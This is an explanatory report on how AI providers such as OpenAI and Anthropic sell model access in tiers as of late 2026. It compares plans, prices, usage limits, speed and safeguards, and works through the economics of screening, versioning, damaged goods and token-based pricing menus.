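# Tiered Access to AI Models: Pricing, Safety and Equity

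## What AI providers sell in tiers, and what separates one tier from the next

Companies that build large AI models usually sell access in tiers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each offer tiers that differ in price, model, usage limits, speed and safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use). These range from the familiar free tier to plans that cost hundreds of dollars a month. A few versions are available only after the company checks who the customer is and what the work is for.

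A model here means a trained program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a reply. A provider usually sells several at once, and the most capable is its flagship. Training ends before the first sale, but answering each request, which engineers call serving, still occupies expensive computer chips for seconds or, on a long task, for hours. The cost of serving one more request depends mostly on the model's size and on how much it takes in and produces, so a company can give away a small model far more cheaply than a large one.

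Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers measure use by counting them. Developers who build a model into their own software pay by the token through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Tokens the model writes (output) cost several times as much as tokens it reads (input), and text the provider has kept from an earlier request costs least. Each kind of token has its own price per million, and the charge for a request is the sum of the charges for each kind. At the rates OpenAI sets for some of its Enterprise customers, a request with 20,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 30 cents on GPT-6 Astra, 6 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 0.3 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so the same question costs a hundred times as much on Astra as on Luna if the answers are equally long.

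A subscriber instead pays a fixed monthly fee for an app and gets an allowance of use that refills after some hours or a week. Subscriptions and API access are mostly sold separately. The $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus doesn't cover API use, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. But the two have begun to overlap. Anthropic now includes monthly API credits in its more expensive individual plans, and both companies let some subscribers buy extra use once their allowance runs out.

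Tiering is older than ChatGPT. In the early 2020s OpenAI sold developers GPT-3 in four sizes, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and charged more per token for the larger ones. It introduced a consumer subscription in 2023. An early version of OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-3.5 on the free plan and GPT-4, then the flagship, on the $20 Plus plan. At the end of 2024 the company added a $200 Pro plan. According to San Diego State University's *Comparison of ChatGPT Plans*, Plus limited use of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, while Pro removed the limit and added a "pro mode" of o1.

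### Two line-ups in December 2026

ChatGPT now has three main parts: Chat, for ordinary conversation; Work, which uses a customer's apps and files to produce documents and spreadsheets; and Codex, for programming. A plan may include a model in one part and not in another. OpenAI's model names join a generation number to a word for the rank within it, and the ranks run upwards in price from Luna through Terra and Sol to Astra. Anthropic's run from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. For individuals in the United States, the plans in early December 2026 were these:

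| Plan | Price a month | Models | Use and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited text chats; limits on tools |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | As Free, with higher tool limits |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 in Chat; GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex | Priority at busy times |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | As Plus, and GPT-6 Pro (run on Astra) in Chat | Larger allowance |
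| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | More use than Pro 100 |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100 | Most use; Ultrafast mode |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | Limited |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Adds Opus; Fable for extra payment | The base allowance |
| Claude Max | $100 | Adds Fable, up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Claude Pro; priority |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | As Claude Max | 10 times Claude Pro's weekly limit; priority |

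OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in the first days of December, lists the models in each plan, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* gives the three Pro prices. The $8 price for Go comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (January 2026), and Lindy, a software vendor, still listed it after Pro 500 appeared. For Claude, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), updated in December 2026, and AI Toolbox give the same dollar prices.

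OpenAI's documents differ on which model its lowest tiers get. The 7 October entry in *ChatGPT release notes* assigned GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go. The December model page and *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* list the older GPT-5.6 Luna instead, while Lindy says GPT-6 Luna is available only in the desktop app. The newer official pages are the better guide, but anyone auditing a line-up should record each page's date as well as its content.

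The gap between OpenAI's flagship and Luna has widened, whichever version of Luna free users now get. In July 2026 the flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that only Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers could use it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced in August that Luna would become the default for Free and Go, with unlimited text chats. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) described Luna as the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI has since released Astra, which ranks above Sol, and the GPT-6.2 generation. Free users got much more usage that summer, but they cannot select the best model now on sale.

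Developers pay different prices, set per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2, at $4 and $20, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Haiku 5.5 costs far less, at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2, but it has different safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

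A lower token price does not guarantee a cheaper job. Franzen cites Anthropic's own tests on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of whether code changes are good enough to merge. Fable at its High setting averaged $6.72 a task. Opus 5.5 at its Max setting reached almost the same score for $12.82 a task, although its tokens cost half as much. Fable at Max cost $44.70 a task and scored worse than it did at a cheaper setting. A buyer comparing tiers therefore needs to know what a finished task costs in their own work, as well as the token price.

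Google also splits its range between general and restricted sale. In late October it opened Gemini 4 Carbon, its newest frontier model, to selected cybersecurity defenders. As of 9 November, most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon instead.

### What can change at a boundary

Any two neighbouring tiers may differ in the model, the amount of use, the speed, the safeguards, the advertising and the data terms. These often change together, which makes it hard to see what a customer is paying for.

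A change of model is the easiest difference between tiers to spot, because the model's name changes too. But answer quality can also differ between plans that offer a model of the same name. ChatGPT Plus and Pro both offer GPT-6 Sol and let users choose how long it thinks, but Plus stops at the High level, while Pro also includes Extra High. The extra level costs more to serve because it uses more tokens at the same price per token.

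Pro 100 differs from Pro 200, and Claude Max from Ultra, mainly in how much use each allows. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states these allowances as a fixed number of tokens, and Anthropic gives them as multiples of an unspecified base. Twenty dollars spent through the API buys exactly one million output tokens from Opus 5.5, but a subscriber to the $20 Claude plan cannot work out how many tokens the plan includes. Allowances can also change while the price stays the same. On 29 October, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500, and cancelled a cut to Pro 200 that it had announced a month earlier. Four weeks later it corrected a metering mistake made at the launch of GPT-6.2, and Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that paying users could now reach their limits up to 40% faster.

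A usage limit can also change which model a subscriber gets. When a Pro 200 subscriber uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro messages, ChatGPT switches automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium thinking, so the subscriber may start a piece of work on one model and finish it on a weaker one. Anthropic leaves the choice to the customer. According to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers who have used half their weekly limit on Fable can pay for more of it or pick another model.

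Providers sell speed in two forms, priority in the queue at busy times and faster output. OpenAI gives queue priority to subscribers on Plus and above, and Anthropic to those on Max and above. For faster output, Anthropic charges developers double the token price and promises up to 2.5 times the speed. Among OpenAI's Pro plans, only the $500 one includes Ultrafast mode, which uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate. OpenAI warns that this higher rate of use does not guarantee faster performance.

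Safeguards depend more on the model than on the plan. When Fable 5.2's filters flag a question about cybersecurity, most Claude apps pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Upgrading from Max to Ultra does not change this. A team whose legitimate work is disrupted must apply to one of Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic's plan table has no row for safeguards, so a buyer who reads only that table will not learn about them.

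OpenAI's tiers also differ in whether they show ads. The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they may appear below replies on Free and Go, but not on Plus or above. Free users can turn them off by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can avoid ads only by upgrading to Plus or by moving to Free and accepting those limits.

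Finally, data terms depend more on whether the customer is an individual or an organisation than on the plan's price. Anthropic may train on conversations from any individual plan, from free to $200 a month, unless the customer opts out. By default, it does not train on conversations from Team and Enterprise plans. Data terms can also depend on the model, as using Fable requires Anthropic to keep data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

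### A checklist, and the boundary between Go and Plus

Anyone who designs or evaluates a set of tiers can answer three questions about each boundary between tiers and record the source and date of each answer.

1. What changes? Go through all six items, and write "no change" or "not documented" where that is the answer. Check each part of the product separately, since Chat, Work and Codex may differ.
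2. What admits a user: payment, location or vetting? Several may apply at once. Claude Ultra has no five-hour limit, for example, but only for verified accounts. Location can exclude people who would gladly pay: when OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, to Pro subscribers in September 2026, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. And vetting can operate without any difference in price. Daybreak Blue, a cybersecurity offer that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, has the same token rates as ordinary Sol and requires OpenAI's approval.
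3. Is the user told which model answered? A name in a menu shows what the user asked for. The record should also cover what happens after a limit, after a safety flag and at busy times.

The step from ChatGPT Go to Plus is a good example to work through because millions of people could take it and almost everything changes between the two tiers. The entries come mainly from OpenAI's model page, its *What is ChatGPT Go?* page and the corresponding page for Plus.

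| Item | Go, $8 | Plus, $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Model in Chat | GPT-5.6 Luna, including for harder questions | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2, up to High thinking |
| Model in Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra and others |
| Voice | Smaller voice model, up to 3 hours a day | Full voice model, up to 3 hours a day |
| Amount of text | Unlimited everyday chats | Message caps possible |
| Speed | Restrictions possible at busy times | Priority at busy times; faster replies |
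| Safeguards | Those of GPT-5.6 | Those of the model in use; extra monitoring on Astra |
| Advertising | Possible | None |
| Training on conversations | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out |

Voice is the simplest comparison in the table. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* reports in its 9 September entry that Go and Plus were given the same three hours of voice and that Go was moved to the mini model, so the two plans differ only in the model. For text, they differ in both model and usage limits. Go, the cheaper plan, offers unlimited chats on a model that costs little to serve, while Plus limits use of a stronger one.

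In the data row, the training terms match, but Go's advertising adds another use of conversations. OpenAI selects ads partly from the current chat and, if the user has personalisation on, from past chats and memory. It does not share the conversations with advertisers. A checklist that covered only training would show "no change" here.

OpenAI describes safeguards for GPT-5.6 as a whole family, including training, real-time checks and monitoring, and it added monitoring to Astra for agents that may have misread their instructions. These descriptions don't establish whether Luna refuses dangerous requests, or answers medical questions correctly, as often as Sol does. That comparison should be listed as "not documented" until the models are tested.

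OpenAI gives Plus access to any user who pays, without vetting. It sells Go in every country where ChatGPT is available but sets local prices in some markets, so the price difference between Go and Plus, which is $12 in the United States, varies by location.

OpenAI's help pages name the model that Go subscribers get in Chat, in principle a single one, but the October and December pages conflict, so even a careful reader could get its generation wrong. Plus subscribers choose from a menu, but ChatGPT may continue with another available model when they reach a Thinking limit, and OpenAI notes that it can also switch models automatically for safety. The company promises to show when an allowance resets, if it has that information, but its model guide does not promise to label each reply with the model that wrote it. An auditor can check whether users are told about a switch by using up the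 allowance on a test account and noting what the screen shows before and after. This test is worth spending an afternoon on for a large buyer, because a firm that has tested and approved Sol for a task has not tested the model that replaces it when the allowance runs out.

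## Working out why a provider offers several versions

The difference in serving cost might lead even a provider with no interest in profit to sell both small and large models. A commercial provider has a further reason, because some users would pay hundreds of dollars a month for a good model, others would pay very little, and the provider can't tell them apart. Asking wouldn't help, since everyone would gain by claiming they would pay very little. The provider can instead offer versions at different prices and let users sort themselves by what they buy. Economists call this screening, and a small example can show which versions a seller should offer and how good each should be.

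### Two kinds of user, two versions

The standard model comes from Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). A single seller can supply its product at any quality q. Suppose a quarter of users are high types, who value quality at 10 per unit, and the rest value it at 6. A high type who buys quality q gains 10q minus the price. Serving one user at quality q costs the seller q²/2. The seller knows these figures but not which type a given user is. For an AI provider, quality could mean the model's capability, the amount of use a plan allows, or the two combined.

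If the seller could see each user's type, it would raise that user's quality until one more unit cost as much as it was worth to the user. At quality q the next unit costs about q, so the efficient qualities are 10 for the high type and 6 for the low type. The seller could charge each user the full value, 100 for the high type and 36 for the low type, and earn an average of 26 per user after costs.

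This menu fails when the provider can't tell which type a user is. A high user who buys the cheap version gets 60 of value for 36, a gain of 24, but would gain nothing by buying the expensive version. So everyone buys the cheap version, and profit drops to 18 per user.

A menu that works has to meet two kinds of condition. Under the participation constraint, each user's version must be worth at least its price to them, or they will buy nothing. Under the self-selection constraint, each user must do at least as well with their own version as with the other one. Two of these conditions determine the prices:

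- Low users must be willing to buy at all: 6q(low) − p(low) ≥ 0.
- High users must not prefer the cheap version: 10q(high) − p(high) ≥ 10q(low) − p(low).

The seller raises both prices until each condition just holds. That gives p(low) = 6q(low) and p(high) = 10q(high) − 4q(low). The last term is the discount that keeps high users from switching to the cheap version, and it grows with that version's quality. High users get this discount because the seller can't observe their type, so economists call it an information rent.

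The seller still has to choose the quality of each version. The top version stays at its efficient level of 10, because nobody else would buy it and lowering its quality would only lose value that the seller could have charged for. Lowering the cheap version's quality by one unit loses the seller 6 − q(low) on each low user, and low users make up three-quarters of the market. But it also lets the seller charge each high user 4 more, which is worth 1 when averaged over all users. The two effects balance when 0.75 × (6 − q(low)) = 1, so the seller sets the cheap version's quality at 4.67.

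| Menu | Low version | High version | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the seller could see types | 6 at a price of 36 | 10 at 100 | 26.0 |
| One version for everyone | 6 at 36 | None | 18.0 |
| Two versions at efficient quality | 6 at 36 | 10 at 76 | 20.0 |
| Two versions, the low one weakened | 4.67 at 28 | 10 at 81.33 | 20.67 |
| High version only | None | 10 at 100 | 12.5 |

Adding a better product raises profit from 18 to 20, which is most of the gain from versioning here. Weakening the cheap product adds only 0.67. The existence of a cheap tier is therefore not a sign that the seller has held its quality down.

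How much the seller weakens the cheap version depends on the mix of buyers. If high users made up half the market, the most profitable cheap version would have a quality of just 2. At 60%, the seller would do better not to offer one. Low users would still pay more than it costs to serve them, but the seller would lose more in discounts to high users than it gained from selling to low users. Similarly, a provider that gained many business customers could have reason to weaken its consumer tier even if its costs hadn't changed.

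### From railway carriages to damaged goods

The French engineer Jules Dupuit described the same temptation in 1849. Some railways ran third-class carriages without roofs, and he pointed out that they did this to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third, not to save the price of a roof. Dupuit nonetheless favoured separate classes. According to *The Engineering Connection*, a history of nineteenth-century work on monopoly pricing, he also showed that charging two prices could make a profit where a single tariff made a loss.

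A roofless carriage is close to what *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) calls a damaged good, a product that its maker has made worse on purpose to charge different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of two Sharp DVD players. The cheaper one could also play European discs, but Sharp hid the necessary button under a plastic cover on the remote control. Owners found they could cut a hole in the cover. McAfee also posted parcels to four cities by FedEx's next-day and second-day services. Tracking records showed that three of the four second-day parcels sat in Los Angeles for a day before travelling overnight.

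Deneckere and McAfee proved that damaging a product in this way can benefit the seller and every type of buyer. Suppose half of all users value a product at 10 and half at 4, and serving them costs nothing. With one version, the seller does best by charging 10, which earns an average of 5 per user, and the low users don't buy. Now suppose the seller adds a weaker version without some features that matter mainly to high users. This version is worth 5 to high users and 3.5 to low users, and the seller charges 3.5 for it. High users would gain 1.5 by buying the weaker version, so the seller has to cut the price of the full version to 8.5 to keep them. Average profit rises to 6 per user, and high users save 1.5 each. Low users now get a product, though they pay exactly what it is worth to them. With a wider range of users, some low users would pay less than it is worth to them.

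The result depends on what the seller would otherwise have done. If only 30% of users were of the high type, a seller with one version would charge 4 and serve everyone. Adding the same damaged version would still raise its profit from 4 to 5 per user, but the price high-type users pay for the full version would rise from 4 to 8.5. So anyone who defends a weakened tier because it widens access needs to show that its users would otherwise have had no access.

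The first form of this example also illustrates Dupuit's point about losses. If the product had cost 5.5 per user to develop, selling two versions would have covered that cost, but charging a single price would not have.

In the late 1990s, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian applied these ideas to software and other information goods and called the practice versioning. It suits such goods well because a company that has built the full product can cheaply make a lesser version by turning off features.

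### When a second version does not pay

The damaged version in the last example worked because it was nearly as good as the full one for low users and only half as good for high users. If it had been worth the same fraction β of the full version to everyone, the seller could have charged 4β for it but would have had to leave each high user a surplus of 6β. With equal numbers of each type, average profit per user would have been 5 − β, so offering any damaged version would have reduced profit.

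McAfee gives the general condition. Let v be what a user would pay for the full version, λ(v) what the same user would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of serving either. A damaged version raises profit if the ratio (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, at the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. This means the people who value the product most must lose proportionally more from the damage. Removing a feature that everyone values at the same dollar amount does not meet the condition, because that amount is a larger share of the product's value to the people who value it least.

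McAfee reports a more general result by Eric Anderson and James Dana. Versioning is profitable if the upgrade raises value net of cost by a larger percentage for users who are willing to pay more, but not if the percentage is constant or falls as willingness to pay rises. Hemant Bhargava and Vidyanand Choudhary (2008) use market share as the test. Versioning is profitable when the weaker version would reach more people than the full version if each were sold alone at its most profitable price. In the example where damage was profitable, the weaker version alone would have reached everyone and the full version half. In the example with β, each would have reached the same half.

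These conditions seem to conflict with Mussa and Rosen's model, where high and low users value the weaker version at the same fraction of what the better one is worth to them, and the seller still offers both. Costs explain the difference. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia, 2026) points out that Mussa and Rosen's range of versions depends on each extra unit of quality costing more than the last, and that competing firms would offer a range too. If every unit in the first example had cost 2, up to a maximum quality of 10, the seller would have sold that quality to everyone for 60. So the first thing to find out about a cheap AI tier is whether it costs less to serve. If it doesn't, the seller gains from it only when the upgrade matters disproportionately to the people who pay most.

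That reasoning treats quality as a single scale, but AI plans vary in several ways at once. Lahr and colleagues prove that with two or more attributes, the most profitable menu is almost always infinitely long if adding versions costs the seller nothing and comparing them takes buyers no effort. The seller can split a weaker version into many near-copies, each suited to a slightly different mix of tastes. Amazon's cloud computing service EC2 offered one type of rented machine in 2006 and more than 400 in 2021, and it now lists 1,366 in a single region. ChatGPT has six personal plans, which suggests that the difficulty of running and explaining a long menu still matters a lot for a consumer product.

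A provider can test whether its own users meet the conditions. Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Second-degree Price Discrimination*, designed two price experiments and ran them with an airline that sells seat selection. One changes the price of a single version to measure how many buyers switch to the other and how many leave. The other changes both prices by the same amount. If a $5 cut to both Plus and Pro raised the share of buyers choosing Plus, the new buyers would care less about upgrading to Pro than existing buyers do. That would favour versioning, because it would mean that people who are willing to pay less overall also value the upgrade less.

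People who use a product more may not be willing to pay more for it. Ghili and colleagues cite research on news subscriptions in which readers with a lower willingness to pay read more, with a correlation of about −0.72. If students with little money are among a chatbot's heaviest users, charging more for heavier use will be a poor way to identify the customers who can afford to pay more.

### Selling tokens to people with different tasks

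People use a language model for many tasks. The provider doesn't know what each task is worth to them, and it can't easily control which tasks they use their tokens on after they buy them. In *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin model each user as having a range of tasks with different values. Results on a task improve with more input tokens, output tokens and fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts the model to the user's data, but each addition helps less than the one before.

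This looks far too complicated for a price list, but the tasks collapse into a single number. Take a simple case in which a task of value w, given x tokens, produces a benefit of w√x, and compare three users with 100 tokens each:

- A programmer has one task of value 10, spends everything on it and gets 10 × 10 = 100.
- A lawyer has two tasks, of values 8 and 6. The best split is 64 tokens and 36, which yields 8 × 8 + 6 × 6 = 100.
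- A shop answers four kinds of customer question, each of value 5. It gives each 25 tokens and gets 4 × 5 × 5 = 100.

The three would also match each other at any other budget, so the seller doesn't need to tell them apart. Each has an index of 10, the square root of the sum of the squared task values. In general, the index is θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) di)^(1−σ), where wᵢ is the value of task i and σ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the tokens used on a task multiplies the benefit by 2^σ. In the example, σ is one half.

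Once θ represents the whole list of tasks, the seller faces Mussa and Rosen's problem again. The earlier worked example can be read as a pair of token plans. If each token costs 0.5 to serve and quality is the square root of the allowance, quality q requires q² tokens and costs q²/2, as before. The high plan offers 100 tokens for 81.33, and the low plan offers 21.8 tokens for 28. Heavy users pay more in total but less per token, 0.81 compared with 1.29.

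In slides for a later talk with the same title, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin prove that a seller can earn as much from a plain menu of token budgets as from any scheme that controls how people use their tokens, such as separate limits for coding and writing. The proof relies on the strong assumption that a user's index carries no information about the relative value of their tasks. In an example in the 2025 paper, users differ in both the number of their tasks and the value of each, and a seller that can't control how they split their tokens between tasks loses around 10% of its profit.

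*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026), a later paper by the same three economists, concludes that the best menu consists of committed-spend contracts, in which the user pays for a budget and spends it on any kind of token at the provider's marginal cost. In the worked example, a low user would pay 28 for credit that covers 10.89 of serving costs, and a high user would pay 81.33 for credit that covers 50. The provider makes its profit by charging more for each budget than the tokens cost to serve. A special markup on output tokens would push users towards longer prompts and shorter answers, even where that mix gave worse results for the same serving cost, so they would pay less for the plan.

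Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview-style account of Smolin's research, describes three forms of this scheme: a wallet of credits that runs out, a minimum monthly spend in exchange for lower token prices, and a subscription fee combined with a charge per token. *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025) shows that a seller can turn any tariff that combines a fee with a usage charge into a minimum-spend contract by including the fee in the price schedule, although in the simplest conversion the customer may get no usage for the minimum spend.

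With a fee and a usage charge, light and heavy users pay in different ways. In a numerical case that Bergemann and colleagues work through, a user with half the highest possible index pays twice the serving cost for each token and an entry fee of 0.08. The user at the top pays only the serving cost per token but an entry fee of 0.71. (The 2025 abstract refers to higher markups for more intensive users, but the paper's formulas give them a lower markup per token.)

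Extra usage on the low plan has to be priced high enough to keep high users on the high plan. In the two-plan example, a high user on the low plan would value the next token at about 1.07. If the provider sold top-ups for less, high users would do better to buy the low plan and add to it, and the provider would have to cut the price of the high plan. The top-up price therefore has to be at least about 1.07, which is more than double the serving cost of 0.5 and well above what a low user would pay for another token.

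### What flat token prices reveal

Developers generally pay the same API price per token however many tokens they buy. This is a strange choice for a company trying to maximize profit. In the worked example, the most profitable flat price is 1 per token, twice the serving cost. It makes a profit of 6.5 per user, less than a third of the 20.67 from the two plans. A flat price equal to the serving cost makes no profit, but users then buy the efficient amount and the total benefit reaches its maximum of 26 per user.

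Toulouse School of Economics interprets flat API prices as a sign that providers care more about adoption and growth than about short-term profit. It adds that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by around 90% in the 16 months after its release.

That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is thin. A flat price could be set at serving cost or at twice serving cost, so interpreting it requires an estimate of cost. Prices can fall because costs fall, and competition, including from open-weight models, pushes them down whatever a company's ambitions. Resale matters too, since a developer who got a large volume discount could build a service that passed cheap tokens on to smaller customers. Published prices also leave out privately negotiated contracts, which Bergemann and colleagues expect to include discounts for scale. A large buyer can check by asking for a quote at two volumes.

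### How closely real plans follow the theory

Subscriptions come closest to the theory when plans differ mainly in their allowance, as ChatGPT's Pro 100 and Pro 200 do. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that resells models from several developers, is closer still. According to Toulouse School of Economics, its subscribers get a monthly budget to spend across many models and can pay a fixed price per request beyond it. In the slides, Bergemann and colleagues show that the single index still works when users can choose between models, as long as returns diminish at the same rate on each, so one budget can cover them all.

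Claude's plans fit the theory less well. Under the theory, heavy users should get a discount, but on Anthropic's stated multiples every paid plan charges $20 for the same unit of use. Heavy users may get part of the discount through extras on the expensive plans, such as Fable and priority at busy times. In March 2026 the $200 plan was still called Max 20x, which implied half the price per unit, though the older multiple may have measured a different limit.

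Anthropic's rule that subscribers may use only half their weekly limit on Fable also departs from the committed-spend model, in which they can put the whole budget into whichever model suits the work. The rule could be due to a shortage of chips or an attempt to charge separately for the best model, and the plan's terms alone aren't enough to tell which.

Giving cheaper tiers a weaker model may reduce a provider's profit. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2025) analyzes a market where users differ in how urgently they need an answer and the provider can produce information only so fast. Under these conditions, the most profitable policy is to give everyone the same service, the one a user with no limit would choose, and to vary only how much of it each may use. Patient users buy large allowances at a low price per unit, and hurried users buy small ones at a higher price.

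Zhong's result matches the batch discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers, who pay about half price if they can wait. But ChatGPT's $500 personal plan combines the largest allowance with the fastest mode, which makes more sense if OpenAI is mainly separating users by how much they value the product rather than by how urgently they need answers. Zhong also places menus of several models outside the theory, and attributes them to the cost of training and to specialisation. The finding therefore shows only that differences in urgency would give OpenAI no reason to put Luna on its cheapest plans, not that OpenAI is wrong to do so.

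The worked example doesn't explain free plans, because its cheapest version is priced at its full value to low users and no seller would give it away. ChatGPT Free and Claude Free make sense only if users bring in something other than a fee, such as advertising revenue, training data or the chance of a later subscription. Those gains can also lead the seller to improve the cheap version. If low users brought in 1 of advertising revenue for every unit of quality they received, and didn't mind the ads, the most profitable quality for that version would rise from 4.67 to 5.67. OpenAI gave Free and Go users unlimited text chats about six months after it began testing ads on those plans. This timing fits the explanation, although lower serving costs could have led to the same decision.

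## Telling a cheaper product from a deliberately weakened one

A provider may weaken its cheap tier to save money, or to push people who can pay more towards a better plan. With ordinary software, the second reason is usually the right one. Once the full program is written, copies cost almost nothing, so removing a feature from the cheap edition saves no money. AI models are different because each answer uses chips that could have been serving someone else.

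The cost of an answer also depends on how busy the provider's chips are. An extra answer costs little beyond electricity when chips are idle, but when all of them are in use, it costs whatever the provider would have earned from the customer it kept waiting. A usage limit may therefore be necessary at peak hours even if it looks pointless overnight.

### Four questions about a limit

1. Does the lower tier run a smaller model, or do less computing for each answer? If it does, it probably costs less to serve.
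2. Could the provider lift the limit at no cost? A yes is the best sign of a damaged good, like the DVD player with the covered button.
3. Is the price gap larger than the cost gap? If so, the provider earns more on the better tier. That alone doesn't prove that it weakened the cheaper one, since it also has to recover the cost of training.
4. Does the limit move with capacity? A limit caused by a shortage of chips should loosen when more chips arrive or demand falls. If it loosens only when a rival launches something, the reason is more likely commercial.

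The answers for four limits in the current line-ups are mixed:

| Limit | Less computing? | Free to lift? | Price gap above cost gap? | Moves with capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna on ChatGPT Free and Go | Almost certainly | No | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Usage cap on ChatGPT Pro 200 | Less in total, not per answer | Only when chips are idle | Unknown | Unclear |
| No Ultrafast mode below Pro 500 | Different hardware | No, while that hardware is scarce | Unknown | Access was due to widen with capacity |
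| Standard speed unless a developer pays for Anthropic's Fast mode | Probably | No | Perhaps, on input tokens | Partly |

GPT-6 Luna is the smallest model in its family, so putting it on the free plan saves computing. The saving is hard to estimate from prices. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost a hundred times as much as Luna's, but OpenAI doesn't publish what either model costs to run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, gives some reason to suspect a larger markup on flagship models. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Flagship prices didn't follow this pattern, because reasoning models carried a premium that averaged 31.5 times. The paper interprets this premium as an innovation rent, the extra profit a company earns until others can match its product. But its tier estimates are based on only 62 observations,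 which are of prices rather than the cost of running the models.

The Pro 200 cap is more suspicious. In September 2026 OpenAI reduced the allowance for new subscriptions, kept the price at $200 and said the change would "reflect our increasingly efficient models". If each task now uses less of the allowance, a subscriber could get as much done as before. But if the cap existed to protect scarce chips, more efficient models would be a reason to raise it. OpenAI cancelled the cut a month later, which is too soon to have built new data centres, although demand can change in a month and a company can move chips from training to serving. If the allowance allowed more use at quiet hours, that would be much better evidence that limited capacity was the reason for the cap.

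### Paying for speed

A slow tier can be a damaged good, like the second-day parcels that FedEx left in Los Angeles for a day. But slower service from an AI model can also be cheaper to provide, as *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) explains. The model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. During writing, the bottleneck is fetching data from memory. A chip can share much of that work among many users by writing their answers together in a batch. A larger batch makes each answer cheaper, but everyone in it waits longer for the next token.

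In a simplified version of their formula, each writing step takes d + eB milliseconds, where B is the number of users in the batch, d is the fixed time for a step and e is the delay each user adds. The chip time per token is (d + eB)/B. Suppose d is 10 and e is 0.5:

| Batch | Time per step | Speed for each user | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 users | 40 ms | 25 tokens a second | 0.67 ms |
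| 12 users | 16 ms | 62.5 tokens a second | 1.33 ms |

The small batch is 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token, which matches the terms of Anthropic's Fast mode. But the example's figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each user added only 0.3 milliseconds, the provider would have to shrink the batch from 60 users to 4 to get the same gain in speed, and each token would cost six times as much.

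Anthropic at first charged six times its usual price for a version of Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times faster. In *Claude*, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded the February launch prices as $30 for input and $150 for output, against the usual $5 and $25. The multiple later fell from six to two, and either could reflect cost. The fall could mean that Anthropic found a cheaper way to serve fast answers, or that it accepted a smaller margin.

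The price of input tokens is harder to explain. Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, says the gain is mainly in how quickly the model writes, not how soon it starts, yet Anthropic doubles the input price as well. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, the time needed to read a prompt doesn't depend on the size of the batch, which would make the extra charge on input look like a markup. One cost-based defence is that long prompts also slow down the writing stage for everyone in the batch, so customers who send them use more of the fast capacity.

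That capacity seems to be limited. Anthropic gives Fast mode its own rate limit and returns an error when a request exceeds it or when capacity runs out. OpenAI may move some developers' requests from its own Fast mode to standard processing if performance has degraded and their traffic is growing too quickly.

Ultrafast gets its speed from different hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI opened the service to a small group of customers and promised to admit more as capacity grew. In *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, it told applicants that it would choose them by "workload fit and availability". Because capacity was limited, OpenAI couldn't simply switch Ultrafast on for everyone.

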